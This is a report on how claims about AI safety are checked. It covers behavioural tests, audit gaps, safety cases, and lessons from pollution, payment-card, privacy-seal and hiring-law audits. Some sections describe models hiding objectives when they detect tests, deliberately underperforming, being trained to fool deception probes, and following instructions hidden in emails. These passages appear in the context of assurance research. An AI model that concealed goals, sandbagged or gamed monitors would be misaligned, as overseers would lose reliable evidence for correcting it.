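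Developers may sometimes be able to learn about rare failures without running millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. Its forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as it tested. Such a forecast assumes that future queries will be of the same kind as those tested, so a new kind of user or attack could make it wrong.

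### Hidden objectives

An auditor cannot verify some claims, however many trials they run. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) discusses hidden objectives, which are goals a model pursues without revealing them. A model that conceals its objective in every test it detects gives the same answers in those tests as a model that has no such objective. The argument resembles Zhao's proof about incomplete logs.

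Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' awareness of being tested as one reason why checking a finished model isn't enough. It adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before outsiders have anything to test.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to a few claims with severe consequences. They accept that behavioural tests are sufficient for bounds on bias and robustness, and for showing that a capability is present. These claims are about outputs, which the tests observe directly. If an agent breaks into a test network, the auditor can conclude that it is able to break into that kind of network without knowing how it works internally. Showing that a capability is absent is harder because a model may underperform on purpose.

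### An audit gap in 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to ask for assurance that tests can't give. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access presupposed by the evidence a rule accepts and the access outside checkers can get. They measure both on a five-level scale: querying a model, reading documents, seeing part of the model's internals, seeing all of them, and inspecting with state authority.

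Twenty-one laws, standards and voluntary frameworks were colour-coded by whether outside checkers have the access they need. Green means they already have it, Amber means special arrangements could provide it, and Red means no outside checker has it at scale. Three instruments are Red, 16 are Amber, one is part Green and part Amber, and one has no colour. However, the colours don't follow from the stated rule.

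| Instruments | Access their evidence presumes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Querying the model | Amber |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Querying the model | Green/Amber |
| Four, including South Korea's AI Basic Act | Querying the model and reading documents | Amber |
| SB-53, California's transparency law for frontier AI | Querying the model and reading documents | Red |
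| The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy | None recorded | Amber |

Outside evaluators can routinely query models, so under the rule the eight instruments in the first row should be Green. SB-53 and the South Korean law assume the same access but have different colours. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have coded how ambitious each instrument's safety claims are, which is reasonable to study but not what they defined. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. Their sensitivity analysis refers to four Red instruments because it double-counts SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Another Red entry covers the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet.

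The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the coding. A law can still accept test results and documents as evidence for a claim they can't support. But the coding is poor evidence of how often this happens and shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

Access has also improved since 2024 and 2025, the the years whose routine evaluator access the coding assumed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported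 that the pilot looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The work at OpenAI involves more than querying a finished model. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

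Giving evaluators better access doesn't necessarily let a buyer see more of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. The evaluators disclosed the redactions, so a reader at least knows how much to take on trust.

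### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers supplement tests with evidence from models' internals. Their pilot has three parts. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, predicts whether a prompt concerns the behaviour in question. Activation patching alters parts of that activity to find which components the behaviour depends on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the relevant structure appeared during that training. An outside checker repeats all three inside an enclave, compares the results with minimum scores fixed in advance, and publishes the outcome even if it is bad.

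Early results from probes that detect deception are encouraging. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. That error rate is still a problem when deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so about 99% of the responses it flagged would be honest. Researchers also train these probes on kinds of deception they already recognise, and deception by a model with an unknown objective may not resemble those examples.

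A more basic limitation is that the pilot's protocol excludes claims that testers cannot check on a set of prompts, such as "this model has no hidden objective". Its model claim is instead that a system reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot could strengthen evidence about refusals, but it would do little to address the problem that motivated it.

The checker also reruns the developer's own code, which can confirm that a result is repeatable but not that the analysis was appropriate. A developer could also train a model to give good probe readings without making it safer. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and hope that agreement between three methods will make cheating harder. They considered full activation patching on the largest models impractical inside the enclaves available in May 2026. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims,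 which would be sensible even if it succeeds.

### Arguing for safety instead of ticking items

Committees write checklists for many systems at once, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a given use. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, explains why those are sufficient to support it, and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

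A bank's main claim in arguing for its payment agent might be that wrong payments will cost the bank no more than £30,000 a month.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No payment above £500 leaves without an employee's approval | Tests of the payment service, and payment records matched to approvals |
| At most 0.06% of smaller payments are wrong | 5,000 clean trials based on real requests |
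| The agent makes at most 100,000 smaller payments a month | A limit enforced by the payment service |

At most 60 small payments a month would then be wrong, each for up to £500, so they would total at most £30,000 a month. A checklist could contain the same three items without showing the reader that the £500 limit makes a 0.06% failure rate tolerable.

Setting out the argument also shows where it is weak. The bank has assumed that employees reject wrong requests above £500 and that nobody attacks the agent. An attacker who took control of the agent could send 100,000 payments of £500, a total of £50 million. A reviewer who noticed this would probably demand a much lower cap on total spending.

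Such a cap would work even if the model had a hidden objective. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have sketched a safety case for "AI control", which means limiting the harm a model can do whether or not it shares its developer's aims. Seth and Sankarapu object that control evidence doesn't satisfy a law that requires evidence about the model itself, and that it is valid only while the controls work. A reliable limit on losses is usually more useful to a buyer than an unverifiable statement about the model's goals.

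Safety cases suit new kinds of system because the developer doesn't have to wait for a committee to identify every hazard and agree on a test. A regulator can set the goal and leave the developer to argue that its design meets it. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model that addresses two hazards. The model might help with weapons of mass destruction, or it might only pretend to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

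One criticism of many existing safety cases for AI is that they start only when the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as to the absence of crashes during testing. A safety case built mainly on tests that found no problems has all the statistical limits of those tests.

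### Objections to safety cases

A developer who writes a safety case is trying to reach a particular conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). For example, a developer arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks might choose test tasks that are unlikely to bring out the ability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, but they admit that badly made ones become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already taken.

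An outside critic can counter some of this bias. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research. METR saw additional private material and published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can compare them. A checklist auditor who found every item present would have had no obvious place to record a doubt about the reasoning.

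Safety cases are also expensive. Thousands of suppliers can share the cost of writing one checklist, but each safety case needs its own author and a reviewer who understands the system. It can become very long and must be updated until the system is retired. A small supplier may not be able to afford a safety case, and a buyer may be unable to judge one.

Agents are also hard to compare when the safety claims made for them differ. If one bank argues that its agent will lose at most £30,000 a month and another argues that its agent will never pay a stranger, a customer can't tell which agent is safer. With a shared checklist, the customer can at least see which items each agent passed.

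### Using both

A checklist can improve the evidence in a safety case. Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields that developers would complete for each kind of harm before citing a clean red-team result. The fields include the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how closely related the prompts are, and how often the same method succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. For very rare harms, the developer would have to state that clean tests are inconclusive and identify the other evidence it relies on. In nine documents published by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

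A scheme could also require a safety case as an item, but a pass would then show only that the document exists. The item should also require that an independent reviewer has challenged its argument and that the supplier has answered each objection in writing. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be free to set their own criteria, partly so that audits of frontier developers don't become "a checkbox exercise".

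Well-understood hazards are better suited to fixed items, because a measure such as restricting access to passwords doesn't need a new argument each time. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning whole safety arguments into fixed rules, but they welcome industry standards for particular hazards, such as those carmakers have. The safety case can then focus on what is new about the system and how the fixed items work together.

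Linking each item to a claim also helps when an item fails. Suppose the bank repeats its test and finds one failure in 5,000 trials. The upper bound rises to about 0.095%, so up to 95 small payments a month could be wrong, costing about £47,500. On a checklist that required a clean test, the agent would simply fail. With the safety case, the bank can see that the main claim no longer holds, and that lowering the approval limit from £500 to £300 would reduce the possible loss to £28,500.

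## Who checks the claim, and how often false claims get through

Buyers rarely repeat the work behind a certificate or a safety case, so they rely on the checkers to look in the right places and report what they find. AI auditing is too new to have good figures on how often checkers pass systems that should fail. Researchers have measured how often this happens in pollution control, card payments and online privacy, and checkers did poorly in all three.

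### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as in most certification. The system has safeguards on paper. Each audit team must have qualified staff and renew its certification every two years, and it can audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm can audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification.

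Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how well third-party audits of polluting factories worked. They already had reason to doubt the audits, because factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

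The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at 45,000 rupees an audit |
| Who repeats the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% unannounced |
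| Whether accuracy affects pay | No | In the second year, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories in the old system without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

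Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors reported 84.5% of readings as compliant, but the colleges found only 55.7% compliant. So at least a third of the auditors' "compliant" readings were false. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By the same calculation, about 8% of its "compliant" readings were still false.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors. The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

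Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone rechecks the readings. If nobody rechecks them, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe.

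### Payment-card scanners and a shop full of flaws

Businesses that take card payments have to meet PCI DSS, a security standard from a council that the major card companies set up. Most online merchants show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire and paying a company to scan their website from outside every three months, with no visit from an auditor.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate. The researchers ran six scanning services on the shop. For each service, they fixed only the flaws it required them to fix and repeated the scan until the service certified the shop.

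| Scanning service | On the council's approved list | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year and $495 a year (same results) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that sent customers' login details without encryption. None found either of two planted flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form, even though each service sent the site tens of thousands of requests or more. Flaws of this kind are hard to find from outside.

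All six services noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but four still certified the shop. The paper's summary says that all six failed to follow the guidelines, but its detailed results put the number at five.

Price was a poor guide to quality. The $495 service used the same scanning system as the $2,995 service, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same result. Approval didn't guarantee much either. A scanning company has to pass a supervised test on a specially built site to join the council's list, so four of these services had already passed a test similar to the one they did badly on here.

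Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accepted cards and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a commercial scan, because banks require one, but couldn't confirm it. The test with planted flaws is better evidence about the scanners, since the researchers knew which flaws were there.

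### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certification scheme can also mislead buyers because of which companies apply. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software signed up to websites with disposable email addresses and installed their downloads on test computers to check for spam and spyware.

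| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. Here, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less if it had the seal.

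Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Sites that visitors would otherwise distrust benefit most from a seal, so they have the strongest reason to apply if the check is easy to pass. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' self-reports. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change at any certified site. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members also seems to have risen, from none in 1998 to 3.4% in early 2006, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

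The result calls for some caution because Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still deserve its seal under those rules. The study is therefore stronger evidence that visitors misread the seal than that TRUSTe ignored its own standard. To check whether certified sites did worse only because they were more complex and had more ways to fail, Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and the certified sites still did worse.

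TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It called its process rigorous and reported that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both figures could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a scheme can turn away 12% of applicants and still attract a worse group than average.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although that group is too small to prove much. Few companies held the seal. Reviews were slow, a backlog built up, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

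### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment is the most useful of the three for designing an AI scheme because it tested a remedy. Rechecking is the easiest part of that remedy to copy. If an audit firm issues 40 certificates a year, four of them unjustified, and a second auditor repeats eight randomly chosen audits each year, the chance of catching at least one unjustified certificate is 61% in the first year and about 85% over two years. This assumes that the second auditor recognises any unjustified certificate it rechecks.

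Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. A pollution reading repeated ten days later should be roughly the same, but two honest tests of an AI agent can easily disagree. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 tasks and two testers each give it 5,000, there is a 48% chance that only one of them sees a failure. A bonus for matching results would punish honest testers unless it allowed for chance. The second tester would also need the same version of the agent, which the supplier may have replaced by then.

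Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. It could probably work for ordinary audit firms that check policies and logs, but only a few groups can test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. An AI company would also object to giving its secrets to an auditor it had no say in choosing. As a compromise, the company could approve five firms in advance and let someone else pick among them.

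The clustering in Gujarat also suggests a simple check. If a scheme sets a pass mark of 95% and most of its certified agents score between 95% and 96%, the scheme's owner has good reason to repeat some tests. Suppliers may have stopped improving their agents once they passed, but repeating the tests can show whether scores were misreported instead. The scheme needs to collect actual scores to do this, not only passes and failures.

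Rahaman and colleagues' method would work almost unchanged for AI audits. A researcher could build a customer-service agent with 20 known faults, such as a key that nobody rotates or a tendency to follow instructions hidden in emails, and send it to several AI auditors as an ordinary client. Buyers would learn more from the number of faults left at certification than from the auditors' descriptions of their own methods. One obstacle is that contracts may prohibit publishing the results. Some scanning companies' terms did, so Rahaman and colleagues had to keep the companies anonymous, and readers still don't know which service to avoid. Owners of AI certification schemes could require auditors to accept such tests and let their scores be published.

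TRUSTe's experience is a warning about voluntary schemes in particular. If passing is easy and most buyers look only at the logo, the suppliers with the most to hide benefit most from certification. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI certificates. A scheme's owner could investigate by comparing incident rates at certified companies with those at similar uncertified ones.

### Employers who decide whether the law applies

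All three studies concern claims that somebody checked, but New York City's Local Law 144 lets the regulated company decide that there is nothing to check. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test each tool for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants.

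For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study from the law's first months, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The evidence doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software to rank candidates, and the one that gave the ranking 40% of the weight might be covered while the one that gave it 30% was not. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish the decision.

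An employer with no audit on its website might therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report somewhere obscure, or have decided to withhold it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The same problem arises when a supplier marks its own items as not applicable, except that these employers don't have to give reasons.

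Withholding a bad report can also be safer for the employer. The city's law only requires employers to publish the figures and doesn't forbid biased tools, but published figures could help someone sue under federal discrimination law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which discrimination is usually suspected. Most tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may not have posted them. Readers can't tell which, because they see only the audits employers chose to release.

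The city's enforcement was also weak. The state's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32.

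If all 17 were real, the department missed 16. According to the Comptroller, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also depended on complaints from the public, and when auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which could settle some questions about scope that a website can't.

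### Scoring promises to the White House

Voluntary promises are even harder to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the paper broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats.

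The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company might protect its weights very well without disclosing how, and some signatories hardly develop models. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could verify, which was very little for weight security.

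The scope was loose here too. The first seven companies' commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, and later signatories' commitments covered models more powerful than their own best. A company could therefore release a weaker product and argue that the commitments didn't cover it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence needed to show it was met, fit each company's role, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The researchers had to write their own checklist because the White House and the companies hadn't agreed on one beforehand.

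### A developer's own rulebook

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier AI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, but the developer writes the rules on each subject. The law doesn't require an outside auditor to confirm that the developer followed them.

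SB 53 solves one problem with voluntary commitments, because violating a developer's own published framework can now be illegal for that developer. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

However, this arrangement gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 5% of a named set of cyberattack tasks, and another promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk". If both release a model that completes 6%, the first has broken its framework, but the second has probably complied with its own.

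The developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. This gives outsiders a dated record of when a promise got weaker, which the White House commitments never did. "We comply with SB 53" could still describe a more demanding promise in March than in September, so a reader has to find out which version applied when the developer released a given model.

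SB 53 requires the first of the four elements of an auditable claim, a published policy with a date. The developer's framework might not identify the records that would show a breach, and nobody outside the company normally has to see them. Regulators are more likely to learn of a violation from a whistleblower or a serious incident, and the law provides for both.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An outside auditor can test whether a developer followed its own rules, but that alone won't show whether the rules were any good. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that experts still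 struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure and agree on little about the main risks.

### Outside auditors in late 2026

Some companies have agreed to outside audits before any law requires them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and commits developers that sign it to monitoring risks, running internal controls and letting outsiders test how well the controls work. On 3 December, the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

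The companies will therefore hire their auditors about a month before those standards are due. An accountant following international standards must confirm that suitable criteria exist before accepting an engagement. An AI auditor hired in December could reasonably insist on a contract that leaves the criteria open until February.

A different objection, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that designed the controls under review. The gap is real, even though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established audit firms.

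Desai's remedies are minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the auditors' work. Gujarat's experience supports independent review much more than minimum qualifications. Its pollution auditors had the required degrees and certification, but they still filed false readings when the factories paid them and nobody repeated the measurements. None of the four remedies changes who pays the auditor, which in Schellman's own business, as in most auditing, is the client.

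Anthropic and OpenAI have also given evaluators a place inside the company, on different terms.

| Arrangement | Who brings in the checker | What the checker can see | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | "Employee-like" access for six METR staff | METR publishes. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI, by agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever the agreed scope of each project allows | The assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
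| White House Accord | Each developer hires its own | The internal controls under assessment | An independent committee of the developer's board oversees the findings and the response |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of the three. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank can't end their visit, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

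Payment is only one source of pressure on an evaluator. A nonprofit that took no money from a developer would still need the developer's permission to return the following year. If it wrote a harsh report, it might lose that access and, with it, much of the work that makes it useful. Announcing the arrangement publicly gives some protection, because people would notice if the developer ended it just after a critical report.

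Redaction is the weak point for readers outside the company. Even a right to remove only narrow details lets the company under review decide what outsiders can read, as Anthropic did with most of the key evidence in METR's October assessment.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with both versions could check that the public one wasn't misleading. The Accord's board committee would be a weaker substitute, because even independent directors have a duty to the company. Delays also need a limit, because a report has little practical use once the model's replacement has been released.

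### An auditor of auditors

Desai calls for independent review, and Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee those who would review frontier AI. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm, and a waiting period for anyone moving between an AI company and an audit role.

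Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The PCAOB decides which firms can audit companies listed on US stock markets. It inspects the audit firms' work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines.

The PCAOB rechecks audits, as the Gujarat experiment did, but it doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a central fund. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law didn't include this. In 2013, the researchers knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

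PCAOB inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, up from 40% in 2022, the auditor lacked enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. Still, two decades of inspections haven't made careful auditing routine. The inspectors do find faults and publish the totals, which nobody does for AI audits.

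An inspection works best if the auditor doesn't know which files the inspectors will open. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after the SEC found that senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and that the firm had altered past work. Former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG were central to the case. Brundage and colleagues' waiting period is meant to address this kind of problem, but it would cause difficulties in AI, because the few people able to inspect an audit of an advanced model are the ones AI companies and audit firms most want to hire.

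A PCAOB inspector can also compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing rules that existed before the work began, whereas an inspector of AI audits would often have to decide what a good audit should have included. The new body could therefore start small, by rechecking a random sample of certificates for common kinds of agent and sending auditors systems with planted faults. Neither task requires agreement on how to audit the most advanced models. If the body published each firm's results by name, buyers would have better evidence than the auditor's reputation well before it was ready to write a full set of standards.

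## How AI checklists compare with established regimes

AI certification is a few years old, but buyers and regulators have relied on similar checklists in other fields for much longer. Laboratories have used the Common Criteria since about 2000 to evaluate security products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. CMMC, which the US Defense Department set up in 2020, applies to contractors that hold sensitive government information. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), from the World Wide Web Consortium, cover how to make websites usable by people with disabilities. EU law on medical devices requires makers to show that a device conforms before they sell it, and the AI Act's procedure for high-risk systems closely resembles this one.

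### How the items are written

WCAG has some items that any two checkers would judge alike. At Level AA, for example, ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 against its background, though that limit is a little arbitrary. A tester calculates the ratio as (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 and L2 are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21, the maximum. One common mid-grey scores 4.48 on white and fails, while a grey one shade darker scores 4.54 and passes.

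Other WCAG items need judgement. For example, an image must have a text description that serves the same purpose for people who use software that reads pages aloud. A program can detect a missing description, but it can't reliably determine whether "photo" adequately describes a sales chart.

The Common Criteria start from a catalogue of security functions. A committee selects the functions a type of product should have and lists them in a protection profile. The supplier then writes a security target describing what its product does, and evaluators check the product against only that document. In the US scheme, the target must match a profile item for item, and evaluators follow tests written for each item.

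In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes this work from experience at an accredited US laboratory. If a supplier claims that its product supports twelve encryption options, the evaluator tries each one and may find that the product accepts only nine. Such errors are rarely deliberate, and arise because someone copied the list from an older product or wrote it from a specification sheet. An AI supplier could just as easily list a safeguard that an engineer removed two versions ago.

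Evaluators also have to show that a product refused something for the right reason. A device that rejects a forged certificate because of an unrelated error hasn't passed, and on an encrypted connection the records may show only that the connection closed. Likewise, an AI agent that ignores a malicious instruction because its email tool crashed hasn't resisted the attack, so testers need to record the cause as well as the outcome.

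Because the tests form a list, nobody is responsible for checking how the items interact. Two security functions can each pass when tested alone but fail when a customer turns on both. The study of AI agent protocols described earlier found the same problem between protocols.

CMMC takes its items from NIST, and a contractor at the middle level has to meet 110 of them. EU medical device law sets broad requirements for safety and performance and leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, as the AI Act does.

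A checklist's items can be clear and still be the wrong things to check. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens and colleagues examined three US security standards, for tax records, payment cards and the electric grid, and found 148 problems that would remain in an organisation that met every requirement. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these and confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems. Even an honest and competent auditor would have had no grounds to fail an organisation for these problems.

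The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a fault in a standard rather than in a product. AISVS item C9.4.3 has such a fault, because a schedule that replaces keys every ten years would satisfy it. OWASP at least takes proposed changes in public. An AI standard-setter could go further and pay outsiders to find ways for an unsafe system to pass every item.

### What a higher level adds

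The Common Criteria have seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), each requiring a more thorough evaluation than the one below. At EAL1, evaluators mainly test whether the product does what its documents describe. At EAL4 they also review its design and part of its source code, and at EAL7 the supplier must provide mathematical proofs about the design. The protection profile or security target determines what the product must do, so an EAL4 firewall may have fewer protections than an EAL2 one.

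An EAL rating can mean little by itself. A version of Windows was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which few administrators of an internet-connected network could guarantee.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tested whether products certified at higher levels have fewer security flaws. They collected records of 5,356 certificates, most of them expired or archived, and wrote software to match the products to entries in a public US database of known vulnerabilities. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them.

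| Compared with the evaluation level | Rank correlation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid | −0.02 | No detectable relationship |
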